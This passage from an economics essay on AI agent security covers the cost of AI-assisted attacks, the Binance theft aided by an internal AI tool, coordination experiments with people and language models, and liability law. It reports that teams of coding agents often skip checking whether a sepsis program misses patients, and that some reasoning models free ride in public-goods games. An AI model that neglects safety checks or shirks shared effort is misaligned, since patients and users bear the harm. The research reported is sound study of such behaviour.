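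To test the argument, Carlini and colleagues gave a language model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 possible flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. For an extension with 1,000 users, that is 9 cents per user, not counting the cost of checking the flaw, building an attack and making money from it. A whole hijacked computer once sold for 10 to 18 cents, so Carlini and colleagues had good reason to call such attacks too expensive at the time.

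They expected the price to fall. One small model found passwords in a collection of emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Cheaper attacks would weaken the protection that comes from diversity. In the earlier example with ten different weaknesses, each attack cost $10,000 and brought in $5,000. If AI cut the cost to $1,000, all ten attacks would be profitable, and criminals would reach 1,000 careless deployers who had been safe.

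Carlini and colleagues also expect models to do work that used to take a person hours per target, such as reading a victim's files to find what is most valuable. This changes Herley's calculation. Suppose 1 in 10,000 targets is still viable and a success earns $2,000.

| Cost of each attempt | Successes needed | How much more common the signs must be among viable targets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 20 | about 500 times |
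| $10 | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | no more common |

At 20 cents an attempt, the criminal breaks even by attacking everyone, so careless deployers can no longer rely on being hard to find. The table keeps the gain per success fixed, but if many criminals used the same models to pursue the same victims, they would share the proceeds, and some of these attacks would become unprofitable again.

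AI has advanced since that test. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but by August 2026 AI had helped Calif build its working attack on PHP. There is still little data on what attacks now cost criminals. Lee (2026), in the Korean legal column *AI & LAW*, relays a case that Google published in September, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of credentials in under six hours. The case shows how quickly an attacker can work with AI, but not how much the thief earned or how many similar attempts failed.

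There is also little evidence of how often attackers exploit exposed agents, since the scans count open panels rather than break-ins. After the PHP emergency, researchers confirmed some break-ins but no wave of them. This resembles the gap between potential and actual harm that puzzled Florêncio and Herley, but it only weakly supports their explanation, because people may never notice that their home computer has joined a botnet.

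### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the company's report on how the thieves got in. The article's title gives the loss in Singapore dollars.

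The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and transfer its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video, and then downloaded malicious code.

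On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) also reports that the compromised computer and the AI tool made the theft possible.

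A criminal looking for the least protected victim would be unlikely to choose Binance, which said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. But its wealth was visible and extremely concentrated, meeting Herley's two conditions for a targeted attack. If the theft was the one success in 58 attempts, it brought in an average of $109 million per attempt, or $59 million if the thieves lose all of the $2.85 billion in assets that Binance froze. The 58 attempts may have come from several groups and differed in ambition, but either average would pay for months of work on each one.

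Once the attackers had chosen Binance, they looked for weak points inside it. When the company closed their first way in, they found another employee. The weakest-link rule may therefore describe the defences within one valuable target even when it poorly predicts which target attackers choose. Florêncio and Herley make the same distinction, arguing that someone whom an attacker has singled out cannot safely neglect any defence.

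In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert describes the company's own AI tools as part of the attack, which exposed the risks of fake job interviews and poorly secured AI at work. Lee, writing the day before Binance's report came out, thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools of their own, but had no confirmation. It is unclear whether Binance's tool was an AI agent, but an intruder who controls an internal agent that can act on many employees' computers has less need to deceive each employee separately.

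A faster response could have limited the loss. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because Binance had to develop new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions. Preparing those procedures in advance would not have prevented the whole loss, since the attackers took 233 million units of one currency from five wallets in the first four minutes.

### Waiting for the first attack

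Binance had to defend many possible routes without knowing which one attackers would try next. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore model this problem for a single defender who can buy a separate defence against each of several threats. The attacker exploits the weakest point, the defender repairs it, and the attacker moves to the next weakest until no remaining attack is worth its cost. Böhme and Moore argue that a defender who is unsure where attacks will come may rationally put off buying some defences until an attack shows they are needed.

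Suppose a deployer's agent has ten possible weaknesses. Each costs 10 to fix, and an attack through any of them costs the deployer 20. Only three are easy enough to exploit to attract attackers, but the deployer can't tell which. Fixing all ten costs 100. If the deployer waits and fixes only the weaknesses that are attacked, it loses 60 to the three attacks and pays 30 for repairs, for a total of 90. Fixing a few weaknesses at random is also worse than waiting, on average. Each fix costs 10 and has a 30% chance of saving 30 (the attack and the later repair), so the expected saving is only 9.

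Better information would change this. A deployer who knew which three weaknesses mattered would fix them in advance for 30. Deployers can also learn from each other, though each would prefer that someone else be the first victim. If ten of them have the same weaknesses and the first victim of each attack warns the rest in time, the group suffers three attacks and makes thirty repairs, at a total cost of 360, compared with 900 if each waited for its own attacks.

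Waiting makes sense only if the losses are small and the deployer notices them quickly. In the example, fixing everything first becomes cheaper once an attack costs more than about 23, and a theft like Binance's far exceeds any such limit. If the attacker could strike twice through each weakness before the deployer repaired it, waiting would cost 150. Repeated attacks are a serious possibility when attackers use AI to work faster, or when a deployer takes weeks to discover a break-in, as OpenAI did after its agent entered the Medicare portal.

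The deployer's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If each attack also cost outsiders 20, fixing a weakness in advance would save an average of 15 for every 10 spent. The deployer itself would still save only 9, so it would wait.

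## How people and language models behave in these games

The calculations so far assume that parties know their own interests and act on them. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this assumption by paying volunteers according to how they play games with the three aggregation rules. Researchers have recently had language models play some of the same games. The experiments with people are the better guide to how deployers behave, because a person usually decides what an AI agent may access. The experiments with models are more relevant to how agents behave once they are running, or to deployers who let an agent choose its own security settings.

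### All three rules in one experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared how two players contributed under total effort, weakest link and best shot. The second player either chose after seeing the first player's contribution, or both submitted sealed bids at the same time. Hirshleifer's theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

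When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. With sealed bids, players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. This difference fits the earlier argument that moving in sequence removes the worse weakest-link equilibria. Most deployers are closer to the sealed-bid case, since they don't see what others have done.

### Large groups and pairs

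The test with two players was an easy one for the weakest-link rule. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tried groups of 14 to 16 students. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever number from 1 to 7 that is, and everybody prefers the equilibrium at 7. The students could not talk to each other, and in most sessions they learned only the group's lowest choice after each round.

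Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* describes what happened when the experimenters changed the cost of effort and then the size of the group.

| Cost of each unit of effort | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 14–16 people | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Nothing | 14–16 people | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
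| 10 cents again | 14–16 people | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| 10 cents | Mostly pairs, same partner each round | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| 10 cents | Mostly pairs, new partner each round | No clear trend |

This experiment is a good test of the assumption that parties reach the best equilibrium, because little except doubt about what the others would choose could have kept the students from reaching it. Nobody could gain by free riding, since choosing a lower effort than everyone else reduced a student's own earnings. The students also understood the game, as nearly all of them chose 7 when effort was free. The pairs were drawn from the large groups, so the same students who had fallen to the lowest effort together reached the highest with a fixed partner.

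The amount of trust needed explains much of the difference. A student choosing between 1 and 7 can expect to earn more from 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that everybody else also chooses 7. This requires 50% confidence in a single partner, but 95% confidence in each of the other 14 members of a group of 15, if they choose independently.

Goeree and Holt's potential function, described earlier, gives a similar result. For *n* players at a common effort *x*, it is (0.20 − 0.10*n*)*x* plus a constant. With three or more players, it is highest at the lowest effort, which is where the large groups ended up. With two players, it is the same at every effort level, which fits the lack of a trend among students who kept changing partners. It doesn't explain the success of the fixed pairs. Crawford suggests that these students, unlike the others, may have been trying to influence their partner's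 later choices.

Large groups do not always settle on the lowest effort. In a related experiment, the same economists put people in groups of nine and made earnings depend on the group's median effort. Almost every group settled on its first-round median. A single low effort barely moves the median, so one doubtful member gives the others little reason to cut back. Deployers may therefore sustain more care against harms that require several lapses than against harms that require only one.

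### A leader who goes first

A well-known deployer might encourage others to take care by visibly doing so first. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested this kind of leadership with 108 people and the same payoffs as van Huyck and colleagues. Groups played ten rounds, and after each round players learned only the lowest choice in their group. In some groups of four, one player chose first and the other three saw that choice before making their own. The leader was either a random member or the first to volunteer.

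| Group | Average payoff, all rounds | Average payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Four people without a leader earned slightly less than the 0.70 they would have earned if nobody had ever chosen more than 1. Having a leader raised payoffs, and the gain grew as the rounds went on, but payoffs stayed far below the possible 1.30. The difference between random and volunteer leaders was not statistically significant. Removing one player from a leaderless group of four raised payoffs at least as much as adding a leader did.

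Cartwright and colleagues mainly blame the leaders. In their data, leaders chose 7 in only 34% of rounds and 1 in 24%. When a leader chose 7, followers chose 5.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for players in leaderless groups of four. But the payoff depends on the lowest follower's choice, so one follower who chose a low number could still waste the leader's effort.

The earlier prediction that a first mover leads to the best equilibrium applied to two parties. With three followers who choose at the same time, each still has to guess what the other two will do. Cartwright and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a leader read a prepared statement urging high effort, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. A large firm's public example may therefore influence a few close partners more than it influences thousands of strangers.

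### Language models in the weakest-link game

Language models usually do much better than people at the minimum-effort game. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they consistently chose efficient efforts in it. They did worse at a game in which two players prefer different outcomes and do best by taking turns, because most models failed to establish turn-taking. Deciding who provides protection under best shot can pose a similar problem.

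Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models. In each of five rounds, ten players running on the same model each chose an effort *e* from 0 to 10. Player *i* received 2·min(*e*) − *e*ᵢ, where min(*e*) was the lowest effort among all ten players. If everyone chose 10, each player received 10, but if one player chose 0 instead, the other nine each lost 10.

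| Models | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 1B | 9.9–10.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 | 6.1–9.5 |
| People in earlier experiments | about 3–4 |

Overall, 64% of the results were within 20% of the optimum. The potential function predicts zero effort for ten players with these payoffs, so the models did not behave like people who adjust by trial and error.

However, high effort is weak evidence of good judgement. The three small models in the first row also chose extreme numbers in other games where moderation was better. In one, a group needed about 1.25 tokens per player per round to avert a loss, and the small models gave 8.7 to 9.8. The instructions for the weakest-link game also told players that everyone would do best if they all chose 10. Reworded instructions produced similar results across the six games, but they still described the challenge as coordinating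 on high effort. Deployed agents would rarely get such a clear hint.

Average effort can also be misleading. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 1, the average is 9.1, but the group is only as safe as if everyone had chosen 1. Ten copies of one model have an advantage over real agents because they tend to reason alike, whereas agents belonging to different deployers may run on different models and have instructions to serve different people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers and generations in games that include a stag hunt, a two-player relative of the weakest-link game in which both players do best if both take the risk of cooperating. If models diverge in such games, a group of different models may coordinate less well than copies of one model.

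Kumar and colleagues found much less cooperation than in the weakest-link game when players could gain by leaving the effort to others. Fewer than 1% of results were near the optimum in a game where everyone could take from a common pool, and 2.4% were in a game where players could give to a shared fund. Both resemble total-effort games, so the models, like Harrison and Hirshleifer's players, cooperated most under the weakest-link rule. But each game had its own payoffs and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

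Behaviour in the game only weakly predicted teamwork on realistic tasks. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models with one standard deviation more effort in the weakest-link game produced reports that scored about 0.02 higher for accuracy and 0.04 lower for quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Do reasoning models free ride more?

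Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, asked whether writing out long chains of reasoning before answering makes models more selfish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each began a round with 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a common fund, which grew by 60% before the players shared it equally. If all seven shared one fund, each token a player gave returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to that player. Players could also join a group that let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

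| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Share giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People gave 18.3 in the experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues modelled their game. The reasoning models gave less than the others on average, but more reasoning raised o3-mini's average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6, even though the high setting also had the most free riders. The clearest evidence that reasoning makes models more selfish comes from the two o1 models, which may differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

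Evidence from newer models gives the finding less support. Kumar and colleagues compared several pairs of models with the same weights that differed only in whether they reasoned at length. On average, reasoning made no clear difference to cooperation, though their estimate allows for a moderate effect in either direction and they left out the leading commercial models. The 2025 result is therefore better evidence about early reasoning models than about reasoning in general.

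### Teams with nobody in charge of safety

Players in economic games usually have a private reason to do less than their share. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar neglect among agents that shared a goal and saved nothing by leaving work to others. A manager agent divided each of two programming jobs among eight coder agents, all running on the same Claude model. The first job was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. The second was to build a news recommender that met targets for attracting views and avoiding misinformation, which also conflicted.

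The table shows how far, in percentage points, the team's safety score fell below that of a single agent doing the whole job. For the first job, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. For the second, it is the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
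| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. A deployer therefore can't infer a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from its results on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients, and when they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4 on the sepsis job, but only from 12 to 10 on the recommender, so something else explains most of the recommender's gap. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the experimenters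 observed them rather than assigning them.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis job, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The next table gives the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, from other changes to the ordinary team.

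| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Naming a safety lead was enough to match a single agent on the sepsis job but barely helped on the recommender. Combining the lead with a written statement of the safety goals worked most reliably. Higher scores involved tradeoffs because the goals conflicted. For example, a program that catches more sepsis cases also treats more patients who don't have it. All the models came from one company, so other models may respond differently.

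Checking the finished program resembles a best-shot game in that one agent that tests it properly can protect every patient. Telling every agent to test it leaves open which one will, but naming one agent settles that. The coders neglected this check because they kept to the tasks the manager had given them, which is often what a deployer wants, and not because they were free riding. The lead also had permission to change any file, so it could fix other agents' mistakes instead of only reporting them.

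A firm that runs its own team of agents can copy this arrangement directly. Paliskara and colleagues similarly found that adding a lead agent helped some teams share a budget. But independent deployers have no common manager to appoint a lead, and few firms would let an outsider change their agents' permissions.

### From the laboratory to deployers

Students in the weakest-link experiments learned the lowest effort within minutes of choosing their own. Deployers usually know much less about each other. An incident may show that somebody was careless, but not how careless the others are. Cartwright and colleagues report that groups coordinate more easily when members can see everybody's choices or talk before they play, so secrecy probably makes coordination harder for deployers.

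However, the students' effort fell as they learned how low the minimum was. Deployers who never learn the minimum may keep their initial level of care, so the first round of an experiment could be a better guide to their behavior than the last. In the first round, people in leaderless groups of four chose an average of 4.2 out of 7 but earned only 0.55, less than if they had all chosen 1. Deployers in the same position would differ widely in their care, and the careful ones would pay for protection that the careless ones undid.

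Rare losses also change what deployers learn from experience. In the experiments, a low minimum reduced everyone's earnings at once. If loose permissions instead cause a loss in 2% of years, 82% of the deployers who use them will have lost nothing after ten years, and may conclude that tighter permissions are a waste of money. Deployers also have trouble knowing how much care would be enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a study of groups that must reach an uncertain threshold to provide a public good, cites earlier findings that such uncertainty makes success much less likely.

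A deployer often depends on only some of the others. With the payoffs used by van Huyck and colleagues, a member of a group of 1,000 would need to be 99.93% confident in each of the others. But a firm that shares a customer file with two partners needs to trust only those two, and at the same payoffs 71% confidence in each would be enough. The results for pairs and groups of three are therefore more relevant to such partnerships, and they are fairly encouraging.

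These weakest-link experiments also gave every player the same costs and benefits, but deployers range from hobbyists to companies with their own security staff. A large company's example can't raise the group above the lowest standalone level of care among deployers, because the least willing deployer would lose money by following that example. The leadership experiment could not show this limit, since all its players gained from the highest effort.

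Everyone who chose a low effort in these experiments shared in the resulting loss, yet large groups still failed to coordinate. Outcomes are probably worse than in the laboratory when the harm falls only on strangers.

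## Liability, minimum standards and insurance under each rule

If deployers don't take enough care on their own, the law can make carelessness more expensive. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a standard set by a court. Varian shows that the better choice depends on the aggregation rule.

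### Charging the party whose care is cheapest

In the earlier example, deployers A and B each gain 10 if their shared system stays safe. A unit of care costs A 1 and B 5, and the chance of failure is e^(−*X*). Under total effort, A supplies 2.30 units and B none, though the optimum is 3.00. Now suppose A must also pay B's loss of 10 whenever the system fails. With B still supplying nothing, A's payoff from *X* units of care becomes

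10*P*(*X*) − 10[1 − *P*(*X*)] − *X* = 20*P*(*X*) − 10 − *X*

An extra unit is now worth 20e^(−*X*) to A instead of 10e^(−*X*), so A stops at ln 20, or 3.00. (Varian's paper prints the fine with a plus sign, but the next step of the derivation needs a minus.)

The result is the same whether the 10 goes to the state as a fine or to B as damages. With damages, B has 10 whether or not the system fails, so it takes no care, as it should under total effort. Varian warns that this result is delicate. If damages exceeded the loss, B might want the system to fail, and each failure could attract many claimants.

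Liability does harm when it falls on the wrong party. If B had to compensate A, A would have no reason to take care. B would supply only 1.39 units, and reliability would fall from 0.90 to 0.75.

A fine can also shift the work to the party that can do it at lower cost. In the version where B is a hospital that values the system at 60, B supplies 2.48 units at a cost of 12.42 while A free rides. Charging A 60 for a failure would lead A to supply 4.25 units at a cost of 4.25, and B would supply none. Reliability would rise from 0.92 to 0.99.

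If a court does not know whose precautions cost least, it could fine every party for all the others' losses. The party with the cheapest precautions would then have the strongest incentive to take them. However, the total fines grow quickly with the number of parties. If 100 deployers each lost 10, each would owe 990, and the court would collect 99,000 for a total loss of 1,000.

### Why the weakest link needs a standard

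Suppose instead that the system is only as safe as the less careful deployer makes it. If A must compensate B, B again has 10 whether or not the system fails, so B takes no care. The lower of the two levels of care is then zero, so the system is certain to fail and any care A takes is wasted. Compensation removes the victim's reason to take care, which is harmless under total effort but not when safety requires the victim's care too.

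Making each deployer liable to the other doesn't help. Their losses are equal, so the two payments cancel, and the best equilibrium remains 0.69 units each, below the optimum of 1.20.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule with the standard set at 1.20. If both deployers meet it, B's payoff is 0.98. If B takes slightly less care, it must pay A's loss in the 30% of cases where the system fails, and its payoff drops to about −2. Cutting care further lowers B's payoff even more, because below the standard each unit of care is worth at least 6 to B and costs 5. A also loses by falling below the standard, since its care costs only 1 per unit. In general, a party below the standard gains from adding care because it bears both parties' losses but pays only for its own care.

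Varian notes that many other equilibria remain, and that the standard helps by giving the parties a common level of care to expect of each other. Taken literally, though, the rule in this example leads each party to meet the standard whatever it expects of the other. If A takes no care, the system fails, and B must either spend 6.02 to meet the standard or pay 10 in damages. A faces the same choice if B takes no care.

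Both parties can go back to neglecting security if the court requires proof that a party's carelessness made a difference. When A takes no care, the system would have failed however careful B was, so B owes nothing even if it was careless too. B could still gain by meeting the standard and suing A for B's own loss, but not if A has no money or B can't identify A. Both problems are likely when the careless deployer is a stranger on the internet.

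The standard also has to be roughly right. If it is set above about 1.59 units, meeting it would cost B more than the system is worth, so B would do better to stop using the system. Even the optimal standard can exclude some deployers. In the earlier group, whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the optimal common level is 0.69, and the 28% of deployers with unit costs above 7.2 would lose by meeting it.

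### When the victims are strangers

The deployers in Varian's model harm each other. When a failure harms only outsiders, compensating them can't make the deployers careless, because the deployers have no losses of their own. Suppose a failure costs outsiders 20 and costs A and B nothing. If the court splits the damages equally between A and B, B again stops at 0.69 units. If B pays five sixths and A pays one sixth, both are willing to supply 1.20 units.

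Strict liability can make the weakest-link optimum an equilibrium, although worse equilibria remain. To do so, it must put the largest share of liability on the party whose care costs the most, whereas under total effort the party whose care costs the least should pay.

According to *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014), courts usually divide damages by relative carelessness, which can distort incentives in either direction. In the paper's example, two manufacturers each make one component of a product. A component is defective with probability 2/3 if its maker is careless and 1/3 if careful. Care costs each manufacturer 16, and an accident costs consumers 90. The table gives the expected harm plus the cost of care for two versions of the product.

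| | Harm needs two defects | One defect is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither maker is careful | 40 | 80 |
| One is careful | 36 | 86 |
| Both are careful | 42 | 82 |

If each maker pays in proportion to its chance of a defect, neither takes care in the first version, although it would be cheapest overall if one did, and both take care in the second, although it would be cheapest overall if neither did. When one defect is enough to cause harm, each maker's care makes the other's more useful, and the makers also compete to pay the smaller share.

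A well-chosen negligence standard avoids this problem, as Guttel and Leshem show with another example. Two parties can each prevent their part of a harm of 100 by spending 20, and a court would make one pay 90% and the other 10%. The first meets the standard to avoid paying 90. The second then meets it too, because it would owe the full 100 if it did not.

However, a firm that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how often it runs its AI agents. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) treats this level of activity separately from the level of care. If each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $500,000 of harm, the expected harm is a twentieth of a cent. The firm would skip any run worth less than that under strict liability but go ahead under negligence, and two billion such runs would cause $1,000,000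 of expected harm for which it would not be liable.

Strict liability also suits harm that passes from one deployer to another. Kunreuther and Heal discuss liability as a remedy for interdependent security problems, along with insurance, fines, subsidies, inspections and regulation. In their two-firm example, protection costs 95, and a firm buys it only if its partner does. If each firm had to pay for the losses it passed on, protection would save it 300 if its partner were protected and 280 if not, so both would buy it. Compensation doesn't make the victim careless, because the victim's own protection couldn't have stopped the incoming loss. But the victim must be able to show which partner the loss came from.

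### Matching the remedy to the harm

A weakest-link harm calls for a floor, meaning a minimum level of care for everyone. Suppose ten firms' agents each hold the key to the same database, and a theft would cost $2,000. Nine firms can secure their agents for $5 each, but the tenth would have to spend $150. A floor would cost the firms $195 in total and prevent the theft. If each unsecured agent instead incurred a $100 charge, the nine would secure theirs, but the tenth would pay the charge because it is less than $150. The thief would get in through the tenth firm's agent, and the $45 spent by the other nine would be wasted.

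For additive harms, charging deployers for the harm they cause usually works better than setting a minimum standard. Suppose 10,000 deployers each add $100 of harm a year, and full care costs half of them $5 and the other half $150. Requiring everyone to take full care would cost $775,000 and prevent $1,000,000 of harm, a net gain of $225,000. If each deployer instead had to pay $100 for the harm it caused, only those with $5 precautions would take full care. They would spend $25,000 and prevent $500,000 of harm, a net gain of $475,000.

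Near a system's capacity, a quota is safer than a price. A website that set its price to attract 90 requests a second might misjudge demand and get 98. In the earlier queueing model, the average request would then take five times as long. A limit on requests prevents this slowdown, though it may turn away some valuable ones.

Best-shot protection requires funding one capable supplier. In the earlier example, a $20,000 fix would save 10,000 deployers $50 each, so a $2 levy on each deployer would pay for it. Requiring every deployer to find its own fix could cost up to $200 million. A prize can help when nobody knows which team is most likely to succeed, but it may attract duplicated work and poor submissions, as curl's payments for bug reports did. If one team is clearly the most capable, funding it directly is simpler.

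| Rule | Suitable remedy | Poor match | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | A floor on care | A price on carelessness | One party pays and leaves everyone exposed |
| Total effort | A price or quota | The same floor for everyone | Some parties spend more than the harm they prevent |
| Best shot | Funding or a prize | A duty on everyone | Many parties pay for the same work |

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the three rules to countries and AI developers. Where safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, they recommend clear standards and broad participation, partly so that developers can't move to places with looser rules. For weakest-link problems, they recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI. For best-shot problems, they suggest concentrating resources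 on important technical challenges and making sure the solutions reach everyone. They also warn that companies may invest less in safety if others expect them to share the results.

Their advice to match the solution to the problem agrees with the economic models. They argue that negotiating an international agreement would be wasteful for a measure that individual organisations could carry out alone. But they don't model incentives or discuss individual deployers. They apply the weakest-link rule because they think unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. That reasoning also fits harms that any one of many independent failures can cause. For those harms, raising the lowest standards doesn't reduce the risk from everyone else.

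### Who could set a floor

A minimum standard for AI agents would have to apply to hobbyists as well as large firms. Several kinds of organisation could impose one, but none would reach every deployer.

| Who sets the floor | What it could require | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A person's approval before risky actions | Deployers who run a model themselves |
| Hosting company | A login for every control panel | Agents on home computers or with other hosts |
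| Add-on registry | Checks on skills and their publishers | People who get skills elsewhere |
| Regulator | Legal duties for all deployers | People it can't find or who live abroad |

A model provider may have the widest reach, because hobbyists and firms often use the same models through its servers. It can see an agent's requests to the model, but not necessarily which files and accounts the agent can open. It also has no control over open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Hosting companies can see which machines are open to the internet, and a few of them host a large share of the exposed agents, but they know less about what those agents do.

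Evasion of a minimum standard matters more when the harm depends on the least careful deployer than when each deployer causes separate incidents. In the earlier population, 99,000 careful deployers and 1,000 careless ones together cause about 60 separate incidents a year. If a minimum standard made 900 of the careless deployers as careful as the rest and the other 100 evaded it, the expected number would fall to 15. But if all 100,000 held the same key, the weakest link would be as weak as before, because the 100 evaders would be no more careful.

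The owner of a shared resource can often set a minimum standard that deployers can't evade by changing models. A company with a confidential file can give each partner's agent its own short-lived credentials and deny access to any partner that refuses inspection. The operator of a public website can limit requests from every visitor, including agents that run on open-weight models. These measures protect only that owner's resource, but they don't require finding every deployer.

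A minimum standard can also burden people who were already careful. Requiring a login on exposed control panels adds no work for deployers who already have one. But if the standard requires an hour of paperwork a year, 100,000 deployers will spend 100,000 hours on it, even though 99% of them needed no correction. Rules about visible results, such as whether a stranger can open the panel, are therefore less burdensome than rules about documentation. A burdensome standard may also push some deployers towards self-hosted models, where nobody else can add safeguards.

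### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm from defective products, which now include software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to its introductory notes, printed in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the rules cover software used over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

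In Varian's terms, this makes sense for flaws in an agent program, because its manufacturer can usually prevent them more cheaply than thousands of users can. The liability is not fully strict, since the victim must show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so judges must still decide how much safety is enough.

The directive covers only harm to individuals. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use for work. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough, though other laws may cover it. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but not if a backup restored them at no cost. The person whom an agent removed from a gym waitlist would probably have no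 claim, even in Europe, because the removal caused none of these harms. Binance could not claim for its stolen cryptocurrency, because it is a company.

Contracts may therefore determine who bears financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. The directive forbids manufacturers to use contracts to exclude their liability to injured people, but it doesn't cover money lost in a transaction. If the bank could prevent such losses more cheaply than its clients, the total-effort result suggests that the bank should bear them.

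Deployers mostly fall outside the directive, because using a product doesn't make someone its manufacturer. A firm may count as a manufacturer, however, if it builds an agent for its own commercial use or sells another company's agent under its own name. A hobbyist who builds an agent for private use does not put it into service commercially.

Free, open-source software is also exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. This protects unpaid volunteers who supply a best-shot good and might otherwise stop. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Whether OpenClaw's developers are exempt depends on how they supply it, because offering it free of charge isn't enough.

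The rules on updates divide responsibility much as the earlier two-stage model of fixes does. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update while the software is under its control, even if a criminal exploited the flaw. It is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. If the owner is also the victim, a court may reduce the compensation, which gives users a reason to install updates. In a similar product-liability model by Daughety and Reinganum, strict liability alone makes consumers careless, and a defence based on the consumer's own negligence corrects this.

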